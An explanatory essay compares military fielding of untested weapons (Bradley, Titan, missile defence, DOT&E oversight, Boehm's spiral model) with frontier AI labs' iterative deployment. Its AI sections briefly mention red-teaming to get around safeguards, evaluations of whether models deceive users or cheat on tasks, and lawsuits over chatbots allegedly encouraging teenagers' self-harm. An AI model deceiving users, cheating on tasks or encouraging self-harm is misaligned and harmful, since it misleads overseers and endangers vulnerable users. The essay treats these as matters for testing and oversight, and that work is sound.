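# Fielding as Testing in Military Software and Iterative Deployment of Frontier AI

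## What it means to test a system by putting it into use

Fielding as testing means releasing a system before its developer knows its important failures and relying on real use to reveal them. Armed forces have often given new weapons to operational units, a step the military calls fielding, and then fixed the problems that emerged in service. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, defend a related practice called iterative deployment. They release models in steps and use what they observe to correct the current model and prepare the next.

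Every complex system shows faults in use that its tests missed. A developer who waited for a faultless product would never release one, so a user finding a fault first is weak evidence that the developer chose to test on users. The question is when relying on users to find faults becomes a choice to test on people whom more work before release could have protected from harm.

### What the term covers

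Testing a system by putting it into use means that the developer releases the system before knowing its important failures, someone observes real use closely enough to notice when it fails, and the developer then changes the system or the way people use it. A failure is important if knowing about it would have changed the developer's decision to release the system or the conditions of release. Unlike a misprint in the manual, a troop carrier sinking with its crew inside is an important failure.

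The US Army decided on full-rate production of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an armoured carrier that could supposedly swim across rivers, in December 1979, and first deployed it in 1983. Between 1980 and 1987, eleven Bradleys sank or swamped during swimming training. After one sank at Fort Benning in 1987, the Army suspended training swims worldwide until it had corrected the problems. These dates come from *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, a 2002 report from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter weapons testing and chose its cases accordingly. The Army released the vehicle before it understood the problems and did eventually act on them, but the fact that this took seven years and eleven vehicles suggests that observation was the weak part of the process. A live-fire test, rather than ordinary use, exposed the weakness in the Bradley's armour,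 but the Army ran that test in 1985, two years after deployment.

Ordinary maintenance also fixes faults found in use, but it differs from fielding as testing in what the engineers know at release. In ordinary maintenance, they have already looked for serious failures and have grounds to expect that any remaining failures are rare or mild. If they turn out to be wrong, they have made a mistake, whereas engineers who field a system to test it planned to look for serious failures in service.

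A limited trial with consenting participants is harder to distinguish from fielding as testing, because it also exposes people to an unproven system to learn from it. But the participants know the system is unproven and can leave, and the organiser decides in advance how many people take part and for how long. Fielding as testing puts the system into normal service, where people depend on it and may not know it is still being tested. Military trials fall somewhere between, because a soldier on a test range knows it is a test but is there under orders.

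Some systems are rushed into use without anyone collecting the lessons. On the day of release, this can look exactly like fielding as testing, and users run the same risk, but the organisation learns nothing. An official or executive who justifies an early release by what the organisation will learn therefore needs to be able to name the people who record the failures and the people with the authority to act on them.

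### How the United States tests its weapons

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, describes the usual sequence in its audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). In developmental testing, contractors and the government check the design and feed the results back to the engineers. In operational testing, the government alone examines whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing measures how well a combat-ready system survives attack and how much damage its own weapons do. The military services run the tests. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon official outside the services, oversees the operational and live-fire tests.

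The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is fit "for use in combat by typical military users". Both requirements, realistic conditions and typical users, help expose problems that engineers miss. The Air Force approved full-rate production of the C-17 cargo jet without testing mass parachute drops, one of the aircraft's more valuable uses. According to POGO, a test that DOT&E insisted on showed that turbulence behind aircraft in close formation made the soldiers' parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse. In operational tests of the upgraded M1A2 tank, the main gun and turret moved without a command and the machine gun fired unintentionally. The Army changed the design, and later tests showed that the changes had worked.

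Congress built this arrangement in stages. A 1971 law required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress, and the services were told to give the testing to field commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users, according to the National Academies. Congress created DOT&E in 1983. A letter from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) traces the office's creation to scandals including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun. The Sergeant York's radar fire control did not work reliably in a 1982 demonstration, but the Army still ordered 146 of the guns in 1982 and 1983. The Secretary of Defense cancelled the programme in 1985.

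On paper, the Director has a strong legal position. The President appoints the Director from civilian life, and the Director can give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code's military title, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches that normally supply the test articles, until it has completed initial operational testing. A paper study or computer simulation cannot replace this field test. The Director must approve the test plan in writing beforehand and afterwards report whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon may not make its final decision on full production until the congressional defence committees have that report. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test unless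 the Pentagon plans to have them operate or maintain the system in combat too.

The rule restricts production, but the section expressly allows the Pentagon to decide on operational use before the full-production decision, in which case the Director is to report "as soon as practicable" afterwards. The Director also has no veto, because the report must reach Congress but does not have to be favourable. For major programmes, the law therefore ensures that the military does not buy in bulk before somebody independent has tested the weapon and told Congress the result.

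How well the office can still do that is in dispute. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In his memorandum, Hegseth cited redundant and non-statutory functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and put the savings at $300 million a year. Sources differ on the size of the office before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, while the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89. The office fell to 30 in June 2025 and had recovered to 45 by January 2026.

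The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some had merged or ended. A clearer sign of reduced scrutiny is its thin coverage of the "middle tier", a faster acquisition route that skips many of the traditional steps. As of February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to GAO figures quoted by the Office of Senator Warren. The oversight office's staff told GAO that the services might use the route to avoid testing. The public has also lost access to the results, because by 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress were demanding an explanation.

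The remaining staff told GAO that they now cover more programmes, some in fields they do not know, and that this raises the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". These staff have a stake in the matter, and no count of missed faults supports their judgement. The lack of documentation matters because the military can learn from early fielding when known defects are recorded, but without that record early fielding becomes more like rushed fielding.

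The older system is slow, however. GAO found in 2025 that the Pentagon expected 79 major programmes to take about twelve years on average to deliver a first capability. GAO's remedy was to bring testers in earlier, test in repeated cycles and ask users for their views throughout. A programme can do most of that before anyone has to rely on the weapon, so faster learning does not by itself require earlier fielding.

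### How a developer checks a frontier model

Before releasing a model, AI developers check it mainly through pre-deployment evaluations. Some measure what the model can do, including whether it could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In others, known as red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke harmful behaviour and get around the safeguards. Developers also test how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it, for instance whether it deceives its user or cheats on a task. Outside testers, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute or the non-profit METR, sometimes examine a model before launch, usually with the access and time the developer grants.

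The developer normally publishes a system card with the release, a document that describes the evaluations, their results, the safeguards and the remaining risks. After release, automated filters scan traffic for misuse and staff investigate user reports. The developer can tighten a safeguard, retrain the model or carry out a rollback, withdrawing the release and restoring an earlier version.

In military terms, most of this is closer to developmental than to operational testing. The developer designs most of the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean for its own launch date. Section 4171 bars full production of a major weapon until an independent tester has reported, but no US federal law sets a similar condition on the release of a model. The Pentagon's guidance for its own AI-enabled systems is stricter on at least one point. It requires government test data that are independent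 of the contractor's training data, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026). This independence matters for any model, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being able to handle new ones.

Outsiders also cannot easily judge how much the labs learn after release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five leading AI companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on the stages before deployment. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. These figures measure publication and leave out Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, so a lab that watched its users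 closely but published nothing about it would look inattentive. That is part of the problem, because the companies hold the conversation logs and incident reports, and independent researchers mostly cannot see them. A lab may well be observing real use with the care that fielding as testing demands, but outsiders would have no good way to check.

### Where a hosted model differs from a weapon

Most people use frontier models over the internet as a hosted service, running on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The developer can therefore change a model for everyone within hours. The Army, by contrast, had to modify some 3,200 Bradleys not yet produced and refit many that it had already built. Developers lose this advantage with open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them on private machines and the developer cannot recall those copies.

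When a system is easy to change, its test results can also go out of date quickly. The Javelin anti-tank missile went through more than fifty design changes after its initial operational test in 1993, and DOT&E insisted on testing it again before the 1997 decision on full production. According to POGO, the new tests led to a redesign that fixed launch failures. A hosted model can go through many revisions in far less time, and after each one the evaluations in its system card no longer quite describe the model in use.

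A weapon also has a mission, from which testers can derive the conditions they need to cover, though they can still leave one out, as the Air Force did with the C-17's paratroopers. A general-purpose model has no such list of conditions. The same model may draft contracts and give medical advice, and as Strauss and colleagues stress, its output varies greatly with the prompt and the setting. Other companies build their own products on top of it, often without the safeguards of the developer's own app, and little published research examines how well these companies replace those safeguards. Before anyone can test a chatbot under "realistic conditions," as testers can with a tank, somebody has to decide whose conditions to count.

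Finally, the users of a hosted model are the public. Soldiers train on their equipment and work under a chain of command, so the Army could stop every Bradley training swim in the world with one order. A lab can switch off a feature, but it cannot brief its users or choose them. Strauss and colleagues cite lawsuits against Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, over bots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. But a large public also puts a model to more varied use in a day than a test team could in months, which is one reason labs give for releasing early.

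## Fly-fix-fly, spiral development and concurrency

People who defend the early release of a weapon or an AI model often call it iteration. Engineers have at least three more specific terms for what that could mean. In fly-fix-fly, they operate a design until it fails, repair the fault and operate it again. In spiral development, they build in repeated cycles and try to resolve the largest remaining risks before committing to the next cycle. Concurrency means producing or fielding a system while its developers are still designing and testing it. One programme can do all three at once, which makes the terms easy to confuse, but the approaches differ greatly in how they expose users to faults. A team following the spiral looks for dangerous faults before anyone depends on the system, whereas a team using fly-fix-fly learns of them from crashes.

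### Why missile engineers stopped relying on crashes

Before the 1940s, designers dealt with the obvious hazards in a first design and corrected the others as they appeared in testing or use. In aviation this trial and error became known as fly-fix-fly, according to *The History of System Safety*, a chapter of the textbook *System Safety for the 21st Century*. Pilots flew an aircraft until they found a problem or crashed, engineers corrected the problem, and pilots flew again. The method "obviously worked best with low, slow aircraft". The pilot of such an aircraft had a fair chance of surviving a failure and describing it to the engineers. The aircraft was cheap enough to replace and usually carried only a few people, who knew that flying was dangerous.

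These advantages shrank as aircraft became faster and more expensive. In the mid-1950s the US Air Force had more than 10 serious mishaps per 100,000 flight hours and lost around $100 million a year to them, according to the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000). By the late 1980s the rate had fallen below 2, but annual losses were approaching $1 billion because each aircraft cost far more.

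Fly-fix-fly suited missiles even less, because a missile has no pilot to report back and cannot land for repairs. Each set of launch hardware gets one attempt, which is usually also its first real flight, according to The Space Review's *Launch failures*. Changes between launches can also undo what engineers learned from earlier launches. A team rebuilding an Atlas launch pad discarded a separate exhaust duct for the turbopump, and the next Atlas blew up just after ignition. If a missile carried a nuclear warhead, nothing learned from a first accident could justify the harm it caused.

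Tests are meant to expose faults, but an explosion during testing at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in 1960 also destroyed the facility that would have helped engineers find more. The Air Force had built a silo there to check that the Titan I missile worked with its ground equipment, and it accepted the site in June. On 3 December the missile, fully loaded with kerosene fuel and liquid oxygen, exploded and fell to the bottom of the silo. The Air Force never repaired the site, according to the museum page *VAFB Operational Silo Test Facility (OSTF)*.

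Some hazards can be found before they cause an accident. When a later disaster in a Titan II silo killed 53 workers, the explosion cut the power, so nobody could open the 700-ton lid or run the elevator. Time reported that the trapped men had only one ladder to climb. An engineer could have found that weakness on the drawings by asking what would happen if the power failed.

Missile programmes stopped waiting for failures to reveal hazards that they could have found by analysis, but they kept learning from flights. One Titan I exploded 52 seconds after lift-off on 5 February 1960, and two more had second-stage trouble in March and April. *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 6*, part of a history of an Air Force missile-testing unit, reports that six flights of another batch had succeeded by the end of June.

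### System safety and MIL-STD-882

The discipline of system safety grew out of this change. Engineers list the ways a system could injure people or destroy itself, judge how severe and likely each one is, and change the design before anyone operates the system. The Air Force Safety Agency described the shift as "identify-analyze-control" replacing fly-fix-fly.

The idea began with engineers who were dissatisfied with learning from crashes. In January 1946, Amos Wood presented a plan for an aircraft maker's safety organisation. That September, William Stieglitz argued that manufacturers needed a safety group as much as a stress or aerodynamics group. He also saw that such a group would struggle to justify itself, because when no accident happens, nobody can prove which design feature prevented it.

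The Air Force set up a directorate for flight safety research in 1950, and in 1958 engineers did the first quantitative system safety analysis, for the Dyna-Soar, a planned crewed space glider. The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Division opened a system safety office in July 1960 and then issued the first system-wide safety specification, BSD Exhibit 62-41. The handbook dates this document to both April 1960 and April 1962, but its number fits the later date. In autumn 1962 the director of the Minuteman missile programme made system safety a contract deliverable.

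The exhibit covered only ballistic missiles, and only up to installation and checkout. In September 1963 the Air Force replaced it with a broader specification, MIL-S-38130, which also covered aircraft, spacecraft and electronics. A 1966 revision added a study of the main hazards at the concept stage. In July 1969, after a review by all three services, the Pentagon published MIL-STD-882, which applied to every service and to a system's whole life. The 1977 version required programmes to rate the probability of each hazard as well as its severity, and to decide formally which risks to accept. The 1984 version required them to examine software in some detail.

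One rule that survived from the 1962 exhibit is that engineers should first try to design a hazard out, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on special procedures only as a last resort. Procedures come last because they depend on people following them even when they are tired or frightened.

A safety engineer on the PAVE LOW helicopter programme found by analysis that a loss of voltage in one radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. The engineer then checked with two other aircraft programmes that used the same system. Commanders quickly banned all the aircraft from certain low-level missions until engineers had corrected the fault. Under fly-fix-fly, an aircraft would have had to crash before anyone found the fault, and investigators might well have blamed the pilot.

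Statistical evidence for the method is weaker. Through 1981 the Navy's F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 5.77 for the F-14, whose airframe had one. The Air Force Safety Agency concedes that newer technology and different contractors probably explain part of the gap. Even with a formal programme, many of the F-14's problems were found only in service, and it needed 66 safety changes between 1973 and 1982, at a cost of at least $110 million. The risk that remains, which the agency calls residual risk, passes to the user and includes both the risks that managers knowingly accepted and those that nobody identified.

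### One cycle of Boehm's spiral

Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the defence contractor TRW, introduced the spiral model in 1986 and published its best-known account, *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, in 1988. He was reacting to two bad habits. Programmers who wrote code first and designed it later produced software so tangled that each repair cost more than the last. Those who followed the "waterfall", finishing full documents for each stage before starting the next, often specified screens that nobody yet understood and then built large amounts of unusable code.

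A cycle of the spiral runs as follows:

1. The team states what this part of the product should achieve, the different ways of achieving it (one design or another, reusing old code, buying a product) and the limits on cost and schedule.
2. It compares the options with those aims and limits, and picks out the uncertainties that could sink the project.
3. It reduces these uncertainties cheaply, for instance with a prototype, a simulation, a benchmark or a survey of users.
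4. It develops the product to the next level of detail, in whatever way best suits the risks that remain.
5. It plans the next cycle, and then the main people concerned review the work and either commit to that plan or stop.

In spiral development, risk analysis comes before commitment, and spending grows with the evidence. Boehm's example is a set of tools that TRW built for its own programmers. Five people, working part-time for two or three months, first spent about two person-months studying whether TRW could raise productivity at a reasonable cost. They found, among other things, that having everyone share one computer would conflict with the need to separate work at different levels of secrecy. TRW then committed 12 person-months to the next round, in which the team surveyed other organisations, benchmarked a network and projected workstation prices. The company waited until after this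 round to commit 15 people for a year to a prototype, and an upcoming 100-person project to using it.

Boehm reports that more than 25 projects used at least part of the tool system, and that those using all of it raised their productivity by at least 50% compared with what a cost model predicted for traditional methods. But the team had underestimated the risk of building the tools to run on the Unix operating system. Many projects writing software for other systems declined to use them. The team had analyzed risks carefully before each commitment, but the extent of this one became clear only once the tools were in use. In this case the result was fewer users, and nobody was harmed.

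Boehm treated releasing early and improving from experience as a different model, which he called evolutionary development. It suits users who cannot describe what they want but will recognise it when they see it. But it easily becomes writing code first and fixing it later, and it assumes that the users' organisation can absorb unplanned changes. That assumption often fails because people build their work around temporary fixes, which then become standards that nobody can remove.

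In Boehm's spiral model, the team uses risk analysis to decide whether evolutionary development is appropriate. If the main risk is that users will dislike the interface, the team should get a working version to them quickly. If the requirements are stable and an error would endanger the mission, the analysis favours a precise specification and a formal proof that the program meets it. The model therefore gives little support for learning from use when software controls a gun's aim.

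The spiral model depends heavily on the honesty and skill of whoever assesses the risks. Boehm warned that an inexperienced team, or one that had bid too low, might describe the easy parts in great detail and skip the hard ones. Its managers would then believe the project was making progress when it was heading for disaster.

### How the Pentagon borrowed the word

In May 2003 the Pentagon reissued its main acquisition rules, DoD Instruction 5000.2, and made "evolutionary acquisition" its preferred strategy. Programmes would deliver a useful capability in increments, with later increments improving on earlier ones. The instruction called this process spiral development when the desired capability was known but the final requirements were not. Each increment would give users the best capability then possible, and their feedback and advances in the technology would shape the requirements for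 the next.

The policy called for mature technology, demonstrations and risk management, so programmes were not free to field whatever they had. But it changed what a turn of the spiral produced. In Boehm's version a turn ends with a decision, and the team may have produced only a document or a prototype. The Pentagon wanted each increment to end with equipment in the hands of troops, whose experience would guide the next one. That is much closer to what Boehm had called evolutionary development, the model he thought hard to tell from code-and-fix.

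Because of the shared name, a programme manager could field a weapon early, call it the first spiral and claim the reputation of a method while skipping its central step. Contracts made this more likely. Boehm had noted in 1988 that the spiral worked well for a company's internal projects, where managers could put off decisions and change the level of effort, but was harder to fit to government contracts, which have to define in advance what the contractor will deliver.

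### Why a late discovery costs more

Concurrency saves time by overlapping work that would otherwise happen in sequence. The United States did this with its early nuclear missiles. It was already relying heavily on Titan and Minuteman missiles that were still failing tests around the time it cancelled the Skybolt missile, partly because of failed flight tests. Time magazine counted 18 successes, four partial successes and six failures in the Minuteman's tests. Decades later the Pentagon took a similar approach to missile defence.

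The cost of a late discovery depends mostly on how many units exist by then. If redesigning a faulty part costs D, refitting each finished unit costs r, and N units exist, the repair costs D + N × r. Suppose a factory builds 10 vehicles a month, the redesign costs $2 million and each refit costs $200,000. If a test reveals the fault in month 3, the army has 30 vehicles to refit and pays $8 million in total. If troops discover the same fault in month 30, the army has 300 vehicles to refit and pays $62 million.

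The difference is even larger than this. Refitting a part usually costs more than installing the right one at the factory, because mechanics have to take the vehicle apart and its unit has to manage without it. When a refit is expensive, managers also have a reason to decide that troops can tolerate the fault.

Sometimes no refit is worthwhile, and r becomes the price of the whole unit. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026) gives the example of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. The programme produced nearly 10,000 headsets in two versions that did not meet soldiers' needs. The Army will store them, except for some it may use for testing. The Navy took up contract options worth over $3.4 billion for six Constellation-class frigates before completing the ship's basic and functional design. In November 2025 it announced it was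 ending work on four.

A defender of concurrency can accept all of this arithmetic and still argue that if a country needs a weapon before tests could finish, the months saved may be worth more than the refits. This was the argument for relying on Titan and Minuteman. The comparison is fair only if it also counts the chance that the weapon will not work, since a missile that arrives two years early is less valuable if it fails a third of the time.

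For a hosted AI model, r is close to zero, so the formula omits the main consequence of a fault, which is the harm people suffer before anyone notices it. That harm also grows with the number of users and the time the fault goes unnoticed, and an update can't reverse it.

### Iterating before production

For several years, GAO has urged the Pentagon to iterate in a way closer to Boehm's. In July 2023 it published leading practices drawn from 14 successful companies, which design, validate and produce complex products in repeated cycles. These companies aim first for a minimum viable product, which GAO defines as one with the initial capabilities customers need to see value in it, and keep improving it after delivery.

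The companies do a great deal of work before they deliver a minimum viable product. They model and simulate the design, and they test a fully integrated prototype with users in realistic conditions before they settle it. They reassess the business case at least every six months and drop technologies that are not ready. They hold back their largest spending until they have validated the product's design, as GAO's June 2026 report explains. Delaying that spending limits N in the repair formula, because few units exist while the companies are still finding the serious faults.

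Most American weapons programmes do not work this way yet. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes and assesses 48 of them against the leading practices. Press coverage highlighted two of its figures, and both need some explanation.

Bennet (2026), in *GAO Report*, found that only one of 19 major programmes and four of 23 on the rapid "middle tier" pathway had fully implemented a minimum viable product. The 19 are a subset of the Pentagon's 75 major programmes. GAO's headline count is higher because it includes plans. Of the 48 programmes it covers, 16 were implementing, developing or planning a minimum viable product that met the full standard, and another ten planned one that met part of it. Both counts rely on self-reports from programme offices, so the true numbers are more likely to be lower than higher.

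Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 rapid-pathway programmes, or 45%, began with immature technology. GAO uses a nine-point scale of technology readiness and generally counts a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. For satellites it accepts level 6, because testing in space is difficult. Some of the 18 programmes started with technologies at level 3 or 4.

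GAO mostly found programmes that were slow to field anything, rather than programmes that rushed unproven weapons to soldiers. Of the eight programmes with immature technologies that are still on the pathway, seven have yet to mature them, and some efforts have ended without producing anything that units could use. The B-52 bomber's new engines started on the rapid pathway, which allows five years, and will take about 14 years to provide an initial capability. These programmes were doing basic technology development on a route designed for fast delivery. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, entered with critical technologies at level 7 or above and moved to full-rate production within five years.

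Developing a system with too little contact with users can waste as much money as rushing it. The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, before terminating it in April 2026. GAO had warned in 2019 that the programme was not incorporating user feedback and that its list of unaddressed problems was growing. Of the 48 programmes in the 2026 assessment, 45 said they used or planned to use feedback from the people who would operate the system. But only 13 had or planned formal agreements to keep those users involved during development, without which a programme can ask for their opinions once and then ignore them for years.

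GAO recommended that rapid programmes start only with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. The armed services have been rewriting their policies since 2025, and GAO reviewed their plans in *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, a separate report published on 3 December 2026. The plans gave stakeholders a say in managers' decisions but did not fully match the leading practices on iterative development, partly because the services hesitated to let managers trade one capability against another. A manager without that power cannot easily drop an immature technology, so the programme tends to wait for it or build around it.

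### One update under three names

Suppose an army flies 300 cargo drones and sends the same software update to all of them in April. Engineers wrote the update to change how the drones detect power lines, after one drone hit a line in March. Before releasing it, they listed ways it might fail, ran it in a simulator and held a review. The factory is still delivering 20 drones a month, and the operational test will not take place until October.

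The development of the same code can be described in three ways. Someone who starts from the crash will call it fly-fix-fly, the engineer who ran the review will call it a cycle of spiral development, and an auditor looking at the factory will call it concurrency. The facts support each description.

Whether the engineer is right depends on what the simulator runs covered. If they only replayed the March crash, the team fixed one fault and would find the next only after another crash, so the update is fly-fix-fly despite the review meeting. To count as a turn of Boehm's spiral, the team had to look for failures that nobody had seen yet, such as a more cautious detector making a drone swerve away from a harmless shadow and into another aircraft. A bad result also had to be able to stop the release. If the army had already promised its units the update for that Monday, it committed to the release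 before the risk analysis, whatever the review concluded.

The auditor is right either way, because concurrency describes the state of the whole programme when the update went out. A second upload may be enough if the October test exposes another mistake in the code, but if it shows that the drones' cameras cannot see wires in low sunlight, the army will have to refit the whole fleet, including about 120 drones that the factory delivered after the update.

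## Deploying before operational testing: missile defence and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy

Two US defence secretaries have argued openly that the armed forces should put a new technology into use before testing is complete. Donald Rumsfeld made the case in 2003 for interceptors designed to stop nuclear missiles, and Pete Hegseth made it in January 2026 for AI models. Both presented early fielding as a way to learn, not just a drawback to accept for the sake of speed. Auditors have had more than two decades to check Rumsfeld's argument, and their findings help in judging Hegseth's.

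### The waiver request of 2003

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is designed to protect the United States from a limited attack with long-range missiles. When satellites and radars detect a launch, crews fire interceptors from silos in Alaska or California. Each interceptor is a three-stage rocket carrying a "kill vehicle", which separates in space, identifies the warhead with its own sensors and destroys it by ramming it. The system's parts stretch across 15 time zones, according to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS.

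In August 2000, after two of the first three attempts to hit a target had failed, the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, concluded that the missile defence test results justified more development but not deployment. GAO's February 2004 audit, *Missile Defense*, recounts that the office made 50 recommendations for better tests and that President Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor. On 17 December 2002, six days after an interceptor failed to destroy its target, President George W. Bush announced that the military would begin fielding the system in 2004.

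The next budget request contained wording that Senator Carl Levin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, read as a waiver of operational testing. On 13 February 2003 he asked Rumsfeld to justify it. Levin said the law existed to stop the Pentagon from producing and fielding weapons that did not work right. Rumsfeld replied that a testing requirement made sense in general but that reasonable people should sometimes waive it, according to the rush transcript in CNN's *Senate Armed Services Committee Hearing on Defense Funding* (2003). He wanted to "get something out there, in the ground, at sea", where the military could test, develop and learn from it, and said it would also happen to provide a minimal defence.

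"If it works," Levin said. Rumsfeld agreed, but said that weapons seldom simply work or fail, and that they tend to work as well as people had hoped or somewhat less well.

The Pentagon dropped the request within five weeks. At a hearing on 18 March, its officials said they had never meant to avoid operational testing, and Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, called the wording "a funding issue, not an operational issue" (Acronym Institute, *Pentagon Wavers Over Missile Defence Testing Request*, 2003). The agency wanted to pay for both testing and fielding from its research budget, which may well explain the wording. But when Levin had questioned Rumsfeld, Rumsfeld had defended a waiver and said nothing about budgets.

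After the request was withdrawn, the Pentagon still planned to do operational testing once the interceptors were in their silos, although the law required that testing before a major weapon went beyond low-rate production. Much therefore depended on whether officials called the project a deployment or a test bed. Rumsfeld told the senators that "testing is required before deployment but not before a test bed", and that this test bed would offer a minimal capability that the military could deploy. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Wants to Field Defenses Without Calling It Deployment* pointed out that the Clinton administration had planned a similar number of ground-based interceptors in Alaska and had called that plan a deployment.

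Rumsfeld and his officials made three claims that could be checked later. They said that nobody could test the system realistically until its parts were in place, that some defence was better than none, and that experience with the fielded system would improve it.

### Why the chief tester wanted the system built

Thomas Christie, who headed DOT&E in 2003, agreed with the claim about testing. He told the House Armed Services Committee on 20 March that he strongly supported building the test bed, because many essential components did not exist yet and his office could not test a system without them (hearing record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2004*, 2003). As an example, he cited the failed test of December 2002, in which the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster, an old model that the finished system would not use. The agency then stopped flying the old booster,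 so further intercept attempts had to wait for new ones.

Kadish made the same point about the system as a whole. He said engineers could not connect the weapons and sensors or test the connections well until the equipment was in useful locations. He also believed the military could keep the system on alert while testing it.

Christie was more cautious about relying on it. He told the committee that the ground-based system had "not yet demonstrated operational capability" and that he shared members' concerns about the precedent of fielding systems without adequate operational testing. In his annual report, published that February, he called the project "a test bed, first and foremost" and said that its performance in a real engagement would be very hard to estimate. His position supports building a few interceptors and radars to test them much more than it supports announcing a national defence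 with a start date.

GAO found in February 2004 that neither the interceptors at Fort Greely in Alaska nor Cobra Dane, a critical radar on an Alaskan island, would actively take part in full flight tests until at least September 2007. If the military had to field the system in order to test it, the fielded equipment should have appeared in tests sooner. No component due for fielding in September 2004 had been flight-tested in its deployed configuration, and the Missile Defense Agency planned no flight demonstration of the whole system before that deadline.

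Levin returned to the subject in March 2004 and asked Christie whether the Pentagon had planned any operational tests. "As of right now, there are no plans for that," Christie answered, although he and Kadish said that some earlier tests had included operational features. The exchange appears in the Arms Control Association's *Top Military Brass Insists Missile Defense Ready to be Deployed*, which also reports that the agency had dropped seven intercept tests since the summer of 2000. It had recently cut the number it would attempt before the September deadline from two to one.

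The agency also put off work that did not require fielding the system. It had begun upgrading a ground facility in Tennessee to test the kill vehicle in a realistic environment, but deferred testing there to pay for other priorities. Its planned flight tests through September 2007 would not address certain decoys and other countermeasures that DOT&E considered simple for an enemy to use. Engineers could have studied at least part of that problem in a laboratory before any interceptors went into silos.

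Christie was right that a realistic test needed real hardware. But the agency's schedule shows that the president's order set the fielding date, and that testing had to fit around that date.

### Predator and Joint STARS

Rumsfeld offered two precedents. American forces had used the Predator drone in Afghanistan before its testing was complete, and flying it had revealed things to improve. He said they had done the same with Joint STARS, an aircraft whose radar tracks vehicles on the ground, in the 1991 Gulf War or in Kosovo.

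These are fair examples of learning from early use, but they have little in common with an interceptor. A Predator flies many missions. Its operators see the video live, notice when the picture is poor or the link drops, and usually get the aircraft back. If it crashes, nobody is aboard. An interceptor, like the early Air Force missiles, gets only one flight. A year on alert can show whether its electronics survive the cold and whether its crew can follow a launch procedure, but only flight tests give any experience of the most important task, hitting a warhead.

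Rumsfeld's remark that weapons tend to work somewhat less well than hoped also applies better to a drone's camera than to a kill vehicle. A commander can still learn something from a blurred picture, but a kill vehicle that misses by even a few metres does nothing to protect a city.

The Predator and Joint STARS examples did not show that the testing law needed to be waived, either. The law limited how many weapons the Pentagon could buy before operational testing. Congress did not intend it to stop commanders from borrowing a few unfinished aircraft for a war that had already started.

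### What a small chance of interception is worth

The argument that some defence is better than none was stronger. In March 2003 the United States could not stop even one long-range missile aimed at its territory. Duncan Hunter, the House committee's chairman, argued that stopping a single warhead could save hundreds of thousands of lives. The administration was asking for an extra $1.5 billion over two years. Even a one-in-five chance of stopping a warhead seems worth that money, provided an attack is at all likely.

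Senator Dianne Feinstein wrote to Rumsfeld that missile defence should instead meet stricter test standards than other weapons, given the harm a failure could cause. Spring (2003), in *No Defense for Criticism on Missile Defense Testing*, replied for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that she had offered no other way of protecting her Californian constituents in the meantime. He also noted that North Korea had made an untested missile operational, and accused her of objecting only when the US military did something similar. He maintained that letting the military use the unfinished system would not make the finished one less reliable, because the Pentagon would still carry out every test she wanted.

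Spring argued well against leaving the silos empty until the system was perfect, but the value of a poor defence depends on leaders knowing that it is poor. On 18 March 2003 Senator Evan Bayh asked Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, whether he would advise the president that the system had a 90% chance of stopping a North Korean nuclear missile bound for Los Angeles or San Francisco. Aldridge said yes. Levin, who had seen the classified estimate, told him to go back and check it. A president who believed the higher figure of 90% might take a risk in a crisis that he would otherwise avoid, and the untested defence would then make the country less safe.

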